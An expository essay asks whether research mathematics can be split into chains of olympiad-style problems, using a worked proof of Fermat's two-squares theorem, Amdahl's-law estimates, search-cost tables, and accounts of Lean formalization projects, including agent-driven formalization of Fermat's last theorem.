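# Whether research mathematics breaks down into chains of competition-style problems

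## What a competition problem, a research problem and a decomposition are

Research mathematics means settling questions that nobody has answered. In competition mathematics, students solve problems set by other people under a time limit. Both end in proofs, and a good many research mathematicians started out in competitions. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known contest for school students, which raised the question of how far skill at one carries over to the other for machines as well as people. If a research project is mostly a long chain of competition-sized problems, a program that solves such problems reliably could do most of the project. Some mathematicians think most research hours do go into steps of that size, while others think the hard part is finding the chain.

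Each country sends up to six students to the IMO. They sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three questions and a limit of four and a half hours, as Smith (2003) describes in *UK Leader’s Report on the 44th IMO, Tokyo*. That averages an hour and a half per problem. The problems cover algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), but not university material. Contestants must write a rigorous proof, not just a correct final answer, as Chen (2026) stresses in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

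A *competition problem* is short, fully stated, solvable by elementary means and meant for an hour or two of work. *MathNet* (2026), by Alshammari, Wen and colleagues, collects 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries. One is to prove that if a and b are positive whole numbers and ab + 1 divides a² + b², then the quotient is a perfect square. For example, if a = 2 and b = 8, the quotient is 68/17 = 4, which is 2². The statement takes one line and needs only school algebra, but the proof is hard to find. Every problem in the collection comes with an expert's solution, so a contestant knows from the start that the statement is true and has an elementary proof short enough to find in the time allowed.

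A *research problem* is a question whose answer, method and sometimes right formulation are unknown when work begins. The statement that someone is trying to prove may turn out to be false. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number in the sequence 3, 5, 17, 257, 65537, 4294967297 and so on is prime, but 641 divides the sixth. The necessary tools may not exist yet either. Khovanova (2009), in *Problem Solving and Research*, calls Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's last theorem, perhaps the ultimate problem solver, but adds that he depended on many theories that earlier searches for the proof had produced. Research problems can also take much longer. Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, contrasts the nine hours of an olympiad-style exam with the nine years that a problem at the research frontier can take. Some of the difference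 between competition and research problems comes from subject matter, since most research problems involve university-level concepts. But Timothy Gowers (2011), in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, argues that more fundamental differences would remain even if the subject matter were the same.

In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The olympiad's coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students', as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, both Chinese companies, announced perfect scores on the 2026 problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with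 humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. OpenAI has also since solved ten major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which prompted Gowers's blog post *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*.

### A worked example: primes as sums of two squares

Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 2² + 1², 13 = 3² + 2² and 17 = 4² + 1². This old theorem is small enough to decompose completely.

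Someone had to notice this before anyone could prove it. Cosgrave's *Fermat's 2-squares theorem* reconstructs how Fermat could have done so. Fermat wanted to know which numbers occur as the longest side of a right-angled triangle with whole-number sides. Trial and error turns up 5, 13, 17, 29, 37 and 41, all of them sums of two squares and suspiciously many of them prime. That leads him to ask which primes are sums of two squares. The primes 3, 7, 11, 19 and 23 are not, so he next asks what separates the two lists. The failures all leave remainder 3 on division by 4, while the successes, apart from 2, leave remainder 1. There is a statement to prove only now, after the question has changed twice. Fermat stated it without proof in a letter of December 1640, and Leonhard Euler proved it in 1749 after much effort.

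The proof below is shorter than Euler's. It uses arithmetic *modulo p*, which treats two whole numbers as equal when they leave the same remainder on division by p. Modulo 13, for example, 25 equals −1, because 25 is one less than 26, a multiple of 13.

If the theorem is true and p = x² + y², then x² equals −y² modulo p, and dividing by y² shows that −1 has a square root modulo p. Conversely, if s is a square root of −1 modulo p, then s² + 1² is a sum of two squares and a multiple of p. For p = 13, the root 5 gives the sum 26, which is too big. Finding two squares whose sum is a positive multiple of p smaller than 2p would prove the theorem, because the only such multiple is p itself.

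That leaves two things to prove. Each is a *lemma*, an intermediate statement that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem.

**Lemma A.** If a prime p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, then −1 is a square modulo p.

Cosgrave's proof starts from Wilson's theorem, a textbook fact which says that the product of all the numbers from 1 to p − 1 equals −1 modulo p. For p = 13, the product is 12!, and its upper half, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7, can be replaced by −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 and −6, which are the same numbers modulo 13. The six minus signs cancel, leaving (6!)², so 6! is a square root of −1 modulo 13. As a check, 6! = 720 leaves remainder 5 on division by 13, and 5² = 25 equals −1 modulo 13. The argument works for every prime in the theorem being proved because the number of minus signs, (p − 1)/2, is even exactly when p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4.

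There is more than one way to do this. Aigner and Ziegler (2014), in *Representing numbers as sums of two squares*, prove Lemma A by counting. They group each number from 1 to p − 1 with its negative and its reciprocal modulo p. For p = 13 this gives two groups of four, {2, 11, 7, 6} and {3, 10, 9, 4}, and the pair {1, 12}. The number of elements, 12, is divisible by 4, so there must be a second pair. It is {5, 8}, the two square roots of −1 modulo 13.

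**Lemma B.** For such a prime there are whole numbers x and y, not both zero and each smaller than √p, with x² + y² divisible by p.

The tool is the pigeonhole principle: with more pigeons than holes, some hole holds two pigeons. The Norwegian number theorist Axel Thue had the idea of using it here. Let u and v each run from 0 up to the largest whole number below √p, and work out u − sv modulo p for every pair, where s is the root from Lemma A. There are more than p pairs and only p possible remainders, so two different pairs must give the same one. For p = 13 and s = 5, u and v run from 0 to 3, which makes 16 pairs for 13 remainders. Aigner and Ziegler print the values:

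| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **u = 0** | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| **u = 1** | 1 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| **u = 2** | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| **u = 3** | 3 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

The value 3 occurs at u = 0, v = 2 and again at u = 3, v = 0. Subtract one pair from the other and ignore signs, and the result is x = 3, y = 2. In general the subtraction gives x equal to sy or −sy modulo p. Squaring removes the sign, so x² equals s²y², which is −y², and x² + y² is a multiple of p. (The other repeated values in the table, 0, 1 and 11, lead to the same two numbers in one order or the other.)

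Because x and y are both smaller than √p, x² + y² is smaller than 2p. It is also a positive multiple of p, so it equals p. For p = 13, this gives 9 + 4 = 13.

Either lemma would pass as a competition problem. Each takes a line or two to state, and a trained contestant who knew Wilson's theorem and the pigeonhole principle could probably prove either within the hour and a half. Cosgrave taught the whole argument in a third-year undergraduate course on mathematical puzzles. *Representation of integers as sums of two squares*, lecture notes from Edinburgh, takes Lemma A as known and proves the rest in about half a page.

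Neither lemma, however, appears in the theorem, which is about a prime and two squares. Nothing in its statement suggests looking for a square root of −1, or finding a multiple of p first and dealing with its size afterwards. The idea of the proof is to look for a square root of −1 and then for a small multiple of p. Once someone has decided to do this, only Lemma A, Lemma B and a line of arithmetic remain.

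### Framework, route and decomposition

A proof like this one has three layers. The *framework* is the definitions, objects and general strategy needed to state the smaller problems. Here it is arithmetic modulo p, which gives "a square root of −1" a meaning among whole numbers. The *route* is the line of attack, which here is to find the root and then use it to find a small multiple of p. The *decomposition* is the list of smaller statements that together imply the theorem. Here they are Lemma A, Lemma B and the fact that p is the only multiple of p between 0 and 2p.

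A different proof produces a different list. Roger Heath-Brown found one in 1971 that doesn't use Lemma A, and Aigner and Ziegler present it too. Its key lemma is that 4xy + z² = p has an odd number of solutions in positive whole numbers. Swapping x and y pairs up the solutions, and since their number is odd, at least one must be its own partner. That solution has x = y, which gives p = (2x)² + z². For p = 13, the solutions (x, y, z) are (1, 3, 1), (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3). The swap exchanges the first two and leaves the third unchanged, so 13 = 2² + 3². Showing that the number of solutions is odd for every such prime takes some ingenuity, and nobody thought of the argument until more than two centuries after Euler, although checking it takes only school algebra.

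Changing the framework can change what the theorem is about. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this larger system, x² + y² factors as (x + yi)(x − yi), so the theorem becomes a claim about which primes are no longer prime there. For example, 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). This proof still uses Lemma A, but it replaces Lemma B with the fact that Gaussian integers factor into primes in only one way.

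A small change turns this into a research problem. If the trick with Wilson's theorem is applied to primes p that leave remainder 3 on division by 4, the number of minus signs is odd, and the product of the numbers from 1 to (p − 1)/2 is either 1 or −1 modulo p. It is −1 for 7, 11 and 19, and 1 for 23 and 31. Cosgrave lists what determines the sign as a famous unsolved question. Yet in 1961 Louis Mordell tied the sign to the class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails in a number system built from the square root of −p. Class numbers are also hard to predict, so whether Mordell answered the question or only replaced it with another depends on what counts as an answer, which olympiad contestants never have to decide.

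### Lean and AI agents

*Lean* is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. It is a proof assistant, a type of software that does not itself use AI and that rejects any argument with a gap. As Riehl explains in Scientific American, a mathematician who receives a checked proof from a stranger needs only to understand the terms in the theorem's statement. Lean also suits decompositions. A user can state Lemma A and Lemma B, leave their proofs blank, and have Lean confirm that the theorem follows from them; other people or programs can then fill in the blanks separately. Formal proofs are laborious to write because they must include much that a textbook skips, although a shared library called mathlib supplies many results that others have already formalized. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a post on the Xena Project blog,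 quotes the account of one such effort, on a problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The work ran from January to July 2022, and its first author had never used Lean before. Google DeepMind's systems at the 2024 olympiad depended on formal languages such as Lean, and experts had to translate the problems into them and the proofs back out. The 2025 system read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

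A *language model* is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to a prompt. An *agent* is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools and sometimes exchanging messages with other agents. Given the two-squares theorem, an agent might write a short program to list the primes that are sums of two squares, draft a proof of Lemma A, submit the draft to Lean, read the error message and try again. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs a loop of roughly this kind. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how a language model writes programs that search for solutions to a mathematical problem, and the system then "evolves" those programs, varying and selecting them to look for better solutions. By contrast, OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access,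 according to the company's statement, reproduced in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

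## The argument that research is mostly routine, and the reply that the split is the hard part

A good contestant could finish the proof of the two-squares theorem in an afternoon once someone has decided to look for a square root of −1. Optimists about AI and research generalize from examples like this. They argue that a research problem can be split into lemmas, and that a program that wins olympiad medals can prove those lemmas to complete the proof. They usually make three claims at once.

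- *Existence.* It is possible to cut any finished proof into contest-sized pieces.
- *Share.* Mathematicians spend most of their research time on such pieces.
- *Discovery.* A solver that is good only at the pieces can also find the cut.

The claim that research can be split into competition-style problems is nearly trivial, so it settles very little. Even if mathematicians do spend most of their time on routine problems, that implies less than one might expect. Most of the disagreement is about how they find the split.

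### Existence: every proof is a chain of small steps

In a formal proof, the kind that Lean checks, every line is an axiom, an assumption or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule. Cutting a million-line proof of this kind after every hundredth line gives 10,000 tasks. In each, the solver has to get from the lines already proved to the end of the next block, and a solution of at most a hundred lines exists. This works for any theorem that has a proof, however long people took to find one.

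Henri Poincaré started from much the same observation in his 1908 essay *L'Invention Mathématique*. A long proof consists only of short inferences of a kind that everyone makes easily, so it surprised him that so many people cannot follow mathematics. His explanation was that a proof puts its inferences in a particular order, and that this order matters much more than the inferences themselves.

A step as short as a contest problem can still use vocabulary that no contestant knows. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalls in Scientific American that he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal but was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. This gap is probably narrower for a language model, which has been trained on far more of the literature than any eighteen-year-old has read. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research group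 Epoch AI that models already had more knowledge than people in some subjects, but that a graduate student with the same knowledge would reason much further with it.

The bigger problem is that cutting up a finished proof requires already having the proof. Heath-Brown's proof of the two-squares theorem is easy to check, yet nobody found it until 1971. Litt says in the same interview that people are tempted to judge a problem's difficulty afterwards from the structure of its proof, which makes hard problems look easy. When the proof comes from an AI, he adds, this habit leads people to raise the standard after it has been met.

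### Share: what free lemmas would be worth

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, holds a view close to the share claim. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Terence Tao*) that within a decade AI could do much of what mathematicians spend their time on and put in their papers, but that this would turn out not to have been the most important part of the job. He guessed that for papers in the top journals, existing methods typically handle about 80% of the problem and the other 20% requires a new technique.

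The 80% figure is an impression, and it describes a share of the problem, which may not match the share of working time. The other 20% could easily take most of a year. But suppose the two shares are the same. A 100-day project then has 80 days of routine steps and 20 days of everything else. If AI makes the routine steps instant, the project takes 20 days, which is 5 times faster. If AI makes them 10 times faster, they take 8 days and the project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster.

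In general, if a fraction r of the work is routine and that part becomes k times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − r) + r/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Routine share of the time | Routine part 10 times faster | Routine part free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
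| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The ceiling depends heavily on how much of research is routine, which nobody knows well. Someone who thinks research is 95% routine should expect up to four times as much benefit from lemmas that take no effort to prove as someone who thinks it is 80% routine, and few mathematicians could say confidently which figure describes their own work. When Patel asked how much of the work in top journals uses existing techniques and how much needs new ones, Tao replied that the data to answer this fully don't exist yet. Litt questions which part is the bottleneck. He told Epoch AI that a tool may save someone the trouble of opening a paper to find lemma 3.7, but not help them have a good idea.

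The formula also assumes that mathematicians will keep doing the same projects, which they probably won't. Many once solved differential equations by hand for physicists. Software now does that in minutes, and, as Tao points out, mathematicians moved on to other problems. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, expects this to happen again. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Deng predicts that people will supply the theories, ideas and frameworks, that AI will supply some of the technical details, and that mathematicians will redefine "technical details" as AI gets stronger. AI might then change which mathematics gets done without greatly increasing the number of papers. If routine work takes less time, idle questions also become worth trying. Litt says that looking for a construction can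 take him a few days even when it requires very little cleverness, and he usually has something more exciting to do.

More importantly, the limit of a fivefold speedup holds only as long as people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. If an AI system could also choose the route, that part would take less time too, and the limit would disappear. So if the share claim is true and the discovery claim is false, AI is a very good assistant and mathematicians get perhaps a few times faster. A much larger speedup would require the discovery claim to be true as well.

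### Fifty lemmas in a row

A chain of lemmas is also fragile. Suppose a proof needs 50 lemmas and a solver gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. On average two or three are wrong, and without a checker nobody knows which. To have a 90% chance of a correct proof, the solver would need to get each lemma right about 99.8% of the time.

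A checker such as Lean mostly fixes this, because it rejects a faulty proof and the solver can try again. With up to three attempts at each lemma, the chance of failing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, and the chance of getting through all 50 lemmas rises to about 99.4%. This requires few extra attempts, since the solver makes about 53 on average and a perfect one would make 50.

That calculation assumes that attempts are independent. But a success rate of 95% could also mean that the solver always proves 19 out of 20 lemmas and never proves the other one. Retries would then not help, and two or three of the 50 lemmas would never be proved. Real solvers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes.

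Retries are also useless when a lemma is false. Suppose someone tries to prove the two-squares theorem using the lemma that if a prime p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, then p − 1 is a perfect square. The theorem would follow immediately, because p equals (p − 1) + 1². The lemma is true for 5, 17 and 37, but it fails for 13, since 12 is not a square. Lean would reject every attempted proof, but it would also reject bad proofs of a hard but true lemma, so even a thousand rejections wouldn't show which kind of lemma this is. Testing the lemma on 13 would show that it is false.

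A split into lemmas can also be wrong even if every lemma is true. If the lemmas don't imply the theorem, Lean can catch this before anyone has proved any of them. But the lemmas may imply the theorem while one of them is as hard as the original problem. Mordell's link between an unpredictable sign and an equally unpredictable class number is arguably an example. No checker detects this, and a solver could prove 49 of 50 lemmas without getting any closer to the theorem.

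### Poincaré, Pólya and Grothendieck on choosing the route

Mathematicians argued that choosing the route is the real work long before anyone could give lemmas to a machine. Poincaré's best evidence was his own discovery of what he named Fuchsian functions, which repeat under an infinite family of transformations, roughly as a sine wave repeats when it shifts by a full period. For fifteen days he tried to prove that no such functions existed, sitting at his table for an hour or two each day and trying many combinations without success. Then one evening he drank black coffee and could not sleep. By morning he had established that a class of these functions did exist, and he wrote out the results in a few hours.

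Here the routine part was small and the search took two weeks, the reverse of an 80/20 split. But this is a single memory, which Poincaré chose to illustrate inspiration, so it may not be typical. A less famous stage of the same work looks more like Tao's description. After finding more functions of this kind, Poincaré set out to construct all of them. He made what he calls a systematic attack and overcame every difficulty except one, on which everything else depended. The solution came to him some time later, as he was walking along a street during his military service.

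From experiences like these he concluded that invention means choosing. Anyone can form new combinations of known mathematical objects, but there are infinitely many and almost all are worthless. He doubted that a machine could ever make the choice, because the rules for making it are "felt rather than formulated". Yet his own hypothesis was that people choose by a rather mechanical search, in which the unconscious mind blindly forms large numbers of combinations and a sense of mathematical beauty filters them, letting only the promising ones through to consciousness. He was objecting to machines that follow stated rules, whereas a language model's preferences come from training on examples, so his objection may not apply to one.

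In *How to solve it*, a 1945 handbook for teachers and students, George Pólya agreed that conceiving the plan is the main achievement, and that carrying it out is much easier and mainly takes patience. He used the term *auxiliary problem* for one that a solver takes up only because it may help with another. For example, the equation x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0 looks awkward, but substituting y = x² turns it into a school quadratic, y² − 13y + 36 = 0. The rest is routine, since the solutions y = 4 and y = 9 give x = ±2 and x = ±3. Pólya also described chains in which problem A is equivalent to B, B to C, and so on down to a problem whose solution is known, which is close to the picture behind the optimistic case. But he warned that time spent on an auxiliary problem may be wasted, and that nobody has an infallible method for finding good ones. He could offer only questions that often help, such as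 whether the solver knows a problem with a similar unknown.

Pólya's examples also support the other side, because they are mostly classroom problems. If even a school equation needs a plan, then a program that wins olympiad medals must already be finding plans, at least small ones, since nobody tells a contestant which lemmas to prove. It is therefore somewhat unrealistic to imagine a solver that is good *only* at the pieces. People disagree over whether the ability to find a split in an hour or two extends to discovering splits that take years to find.

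Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, had a more radical idea of preparation. He said that one should never try to prove anything that is not almost obvious. Jackson's biographical article *Comme Appelé du Néant* quotes Arthur Ogus of Berkeley, who explains that if a result doesn't yet look almost obvious, you are not ready to work on it and should prepare the way first. Grothendieck disliked the usual practice of picking a well-formulated problem and knocking away at it, which he compared to opening a nut with a hammer and chisel. He preferred to soak the nut. In the passage, which the online mathematics reference nLab reproduces in English, the shell softens over weeks and months until it can be opened by hand. He also compared the theory to a rising sea that slowly surrounds the resistant land.

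A proof that Grothendieck would have been happy with consists almost entirely of easy steps, which makes it an ideal example for the existence claim. But nearly all the invention went into choosing the definitions that allowed those steps to make sense. Generality alone isn't enough. Nicholas Katz of Princeton told Jackson that in less gifted hands the same approach leads to "sterile generalities", and that Grothendieck somehow knew which general things to think about. Skill with the small pieces seems to have mattered much less. According to a well-known story, when someone asked him to consider an actual prime number, he suggested 57, which isn't prime because it equals 3 × 19.

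Grothendieck's way of working is not a model for all of mathematics. In a 1986 letter to him, part of which appears in The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014), Jean-Pierre Serre granted that dissolving problems in a tide of general theory had worked for topological vector spaces and algebraic geometry, but thought it "not so clear for number theory". Plenty of good research, including Serre's, attacks a stated problem directly. The share of routine work and the difficulty of splitting up a problem probably vary widely by field.

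### Litt and Tao on what contests leave out

Litt made the recent version of the counterargument in July 2025, just after the olympiad results. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, he points out, as Riehl does, that high-quality research takes months or years, much longer than competition problems. He lists the likely obstacles as long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and says that some or all of them might soon be overcome or might already have been.

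A six-month project contains about 1,000 working hours, or nearly 700 olympiad-sized slots. If the slots were independent, length alone would not be much of an obstacle, because 700 copies of a program could finish them in a morning. But what is worth trying in slot 400 depends on what happened in the 399 before it. Tao described AI tools' weakness at this kind of cumulative work to Patel by comparing them to machines that can jump higher than any person but cannot grab a handhold partway up, stay there and jump again. As of March 2026, he said, AI tools had been very bad at making partial progress and at identifying the intermediate stages to aim for.

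Some of the pieces come from other people. Litt told Epoch AI about a problem that he met in a talk in 2016, failed to solve, kept in the back of his mind and solved in 2024. The solution relied on a result that other mathematicians proved only in 2023, using ideas that he says he would not have thought of. Working alone, he might not have solved the problem even in a hundred years. If he had tried to break the problem into steps in 2016, he could not have included that result, except perhaps as something he hoped was true.

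Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that solving them requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. If they are right, nobody can split such a problem into lemmas until the new framework exists. Tao did allow for some exceptions. The four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, was proved by a computer check of an enormous number of cases, and nobody has found a conceptually elegant proof since. The feeling that a problem needs new mathematics is also only a forecast. Tao was speaking while the Riemann hypothesis was still open, and his remark can now be tested against the AI-assisted proof of November 2026. In the Epoch AI interview, Litt forecast that within ten years no AI would autonomously solve any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that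 include the Riemann hypothesis. Whether that forecast has already failed depends on how much of the November proof, and of the 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, counts as the AI's own.

### The reply: finding the cut is also a search

The best reply is that choosing the route is the hard part but isn't a different kind of activity, because people find routes by trying them. Poincaré tried a great number of combinations, and Pólya's questions are ways of deciding what to try next. Allen Newell, who helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs in the 1950s, had studied with Pólya, as Gigerenzer and Goldstein note in a chapter on Newell's collaborator Herbert Simon. Litt, who is not enthusiastic about the optimistic case, gives a similar account of theory-building. Ordinary mathematicians work through lots of examples and notice patterns, and then someone packages the patterns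 into a new object. He told Epoch AI that the theory people credit to the most brilliant mathematicians rests on a background of this kind of hard work.

If that is right, then a machine that can easily prove or refute small statements speeds up the routine 80% and also makes each proposed split easier to test. How much this helps depends on when mathematicians find out that a split doesn't work.

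Suppose a proof requires several choices in a row, each with ten options, and only one sequence of choices works. If a solver learns nothing until it has worked through a complete plan, it may have to try as many as 100,000 plans for five choices and 10 billion for ten. If it can test each choice and reliably detect a wrong one before making the next, it needs at most 50 tests for five choices and 100 for ten.

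Real tests fall in between. The table shows the average number of tests needed to follow up every partial plan that has not yet failed a test, assuming that the test never rejects the right option.

| Test after each choice | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|
| None until the plan is complete | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Rejects half of the wrong options | about 8,800 | about 27 million |
| Rejects nine in ten | 140 | about 500 |
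| Rejects all of them | 50 | 100 |

The jump between the second and third rows comes from how many wrong plans survive the test. A plan that has already gone wrong has ten continuations, all of them wrong. If the test catches nine in ten, one survives on average, so dead ends accumulate slowly. If it catches only half, five survive, and the number of dead ends grows about fivefold at every stage. This can make a search hopeless even if it would be easy with a good test.

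More computers help, but not enough to make up for the lack of early feedback. If each test takes an hour and a half and 10,000 copies of a program run in parallel, the ten-stage search takes about 170 years without such feedback. A test that rejects half of the wrong options cuts this to nearly six months, and one that rejects nine in ten cuts it to about 15 hours.

Some parts of mathematics already have good tests. Trying 13 is enough to refute the false lemma about p − 1, and a short program can often find a point where a conjectured inequality fails. The order of testing also matters. Pólya advises against checking minor details before there is good reason to believe the major steps. The equivalent for a machine is to start with the least certain lemma, since a bad split will probably fail there.

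The search gets much harder when mathematicians can't tell whether a half-built theory is working. Grothendieck compared this kind of work to a rising sea, where for a long time "nothing seems to happen, nothing moves", in the translation on nLab. A solver that dropped unpromising routes would have given up long before the theory reached the problem. Tao similarly complained to Patel that mathematicians have no way to evaluate partial progress that compares with checking a finished proof. Lean gives them a formal language for proofs, and he would like something comparable for strategies, but nobody knows yet what it would look like.

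Early feedback can also be misleading. Tao gives the example of Copernicus's system of planets circling the sun, which at first made worse predictions than the older system with the Earth at the centre. If a test rejects the right option 10% of the time at each of ten stages, the right route will survive all ten only about 35% of the time.

The example also assumes that the right option is on the list. If a problem needs an idea that nobody has had, it is not clear what options the solver is choosing among. Litt sees a continuum, since a new technique is arguably a hundred known things put together in some way. On that view the right option is always on the list, but the list is enormous. With 1,000 known techniques, there are about 166 million ways to pick three, before anyone has worked out how to combine them. Searching at that scale is infeasible without a very good sense of which combinations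 to ignore, which was more or less Poincaré's point.

Whether AI systems can acquire such a sense was an open question among mathematicians in the summer of 2026. Several of those who spoke to Understanding AI at that year's international congress thought AI would not be good at building theories. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the year's Fields medallists, was sceptical, recalling that people had said AI would never do mathematics, and then that it could do contests but would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence so far fitted either outcome. Litt, asked in his own interview what he had not yet seen from AI, said a new and interesting definition would be a sign, as would a conjecture about a phenomenon nobody had noticed. Definitions and conjectures of this kind come before there is a theorem to break into smaller problems.

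## Known proofs cut into small tasks for computer checking

The existence claim is that people can cut any finished proof into contest-sized pieces. Checking a proof in Lean requires roughly this, because someone has to write out every step. Formalization projects therefore test the claim in practice, and their success with some very hard proofs supports it. They are much weaker evidence about the discovery claim, since most started from a proof that someone had already found.

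### How a blueprint works

A *blueprint* is a detailed plan of a proof. Someone who understands the proof writes the blueprint in ordinary mathematical language, but in more detail than a journal article. Each definition and lemma has its own entry, which lists the earlier entries it uses and, for a lemma, gives a short proof. Software turns these lists into a graph, with entries as nodes and dependencies as arrows.

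A blueprint for the two-squares theorem would be tiny. Arrows would run from Wilson's theorem to Lemma A, from Lemma A to Lemma B, which uses the square root s, and from Lemma B to the theorem. Mathlib already contains Wilson's theorem, so nobody would have to prove it again.

Next, someone states each node in Lean and puts the word "sorry" where the proof should go. One contributor can then prove Lemma B while another is stuck on Lemma A. Contributors claim a node, replace its "sorry" with a proof and submit it, and Lean rechecks the project. The theorem has a complete proof once no "sorry" is left.

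Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If a contributor defined "prime" wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so people still have to read the definitions.

### Three weeks on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem

In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which is about sets that grow little under addition. For example, the set of all binary strings of length 10 that start with 000 doesn't grow at all, because adding two of them digit by digit, without carrying, always gives another string that starts with 000. According to the theorem, a fairly small number of shifted copies of some set like this one will cover any set that grows only a little.

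The proof is 33 pages long and relies little on other papers, which made it a good candidate for Lean, according to the online magazine Plus. About thirty people took part, and not all of them worked in combinatorics. On 13 November, Tao wrote that the project was only just getting started (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023, a record of discussions among Lean users). On 5 December, Lean accepted the whole proof.

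One of the first tasks was a covering lemma that didn't depend on anything else in the project. Most of the other steps used Ruzsa distance, for which the organizers gave a placeholder definition. According to the Zulip Chat Archive, they suggested that people could start on later steps before anyone had a working definition, by assuming a few lemmas about the distance.

Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating the contributors, many of whom could prove a lemma without understanding the whole proof. This "decoupling", as Tao calls it, depended on a very good blueprint. Floris van Doorn, who proved some of the nodes, remarked in Tao's thread that it isn't easy to write a proof in enough detail for an outsider to formalize one lemma without knowing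 the context.

Tao found that the mathematically interesting parts were relatively easy to formalize and that the technical steps people call obvious took longest, especially some properties of independent random variables. Rémy Degenne contributed more than 5,000 lines and thought that none of them had to do with the main part of the paper. They all concerned facts about entropy recalled in an appendix.

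This isn't good evidence for the share claim, because formalization makes routine work look like a larger part of research than it is. The basic facts about independent random variables were missing from mathlib but were already in textbooks, so the four authors presumably spent very little of their research time on them.

Kevin Buzzard raised a different doubt in the same thread. He pointed out that some combinatorics needs little beyond the basic axioms, while recent results in algebraic number theory can rest on thousands of pages of earlier work. Thirty people working for three weeks might make no progress on a proof of that kind.

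### Fermat's last theorem in 11 days

Buzzard was himself formalizing such a proof, that of Fermat's last theorem, with £1 million in funding over five years. He had promised his funders only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized the whole proof in 11 days, working largely autonomously (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

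The agents shared a platform called Prove2Me, from Columbia University's DAPLab. *Prove2Me* (DAPLab, 2026) describes a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, which the platform divides into "missions" that people or agents can take on in parallel. Earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of dependencies and duplicated work, according to DAPLab. This suggests that a strong solver is not enough on its own. Specialized software may not be essential, though. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database.

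By Anthropic's count, the August version has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs. It runs to about 13 million lines, while Wiles's original paper was 129 pages long. Without generated boilerplate, it has 10.5 million lines, or about 19 per theorem or lemma. The project averaged about 110 theorems an hour, counting day and night.

This is very strong evidence for the existence claim. Many of the half a million lemmas must be far easier than any olympiad problem, and the agents divided up much of the proof themselves. But number theorists had already spent thirty years explaining that proof to one another. Buzzard, who compiled and checked the code, writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it follows a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. As far as he can tell, it adds nothing to the early literature. Its argument works only for prime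 exponents from 17 upwards, and another team had already formalized the smaller ones. He was impressed instead by the prospect of machines checking new research as it appears.

Such checks will sometimes reveal that there is no complete proof to divide into small tasks. *Beyond the Library* (2026), for example, describes a system that formalized the main theorems of seven research papers and found a gap in a proof published at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Even correct papers routinely leave out steps, so whoever formalizes them has to do some mathematics as well as translation.

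### Provers that make their own splits

Automated provers now run the blueprint cycle by themselves. A language model writes a sketch, which is a series of Lean statements leading to the theorem, with a "sorry" for each missing proof. The prover treats each "sorry" as a subgoal and tries to prove it, splits it again if that fails, and changes the sketch if splitting doesn't help either. Sometimes the sketch has to change because it contains a false lemma, such as the earlier one that p − 1 is always a perfect square, which can't be proved however it is split.

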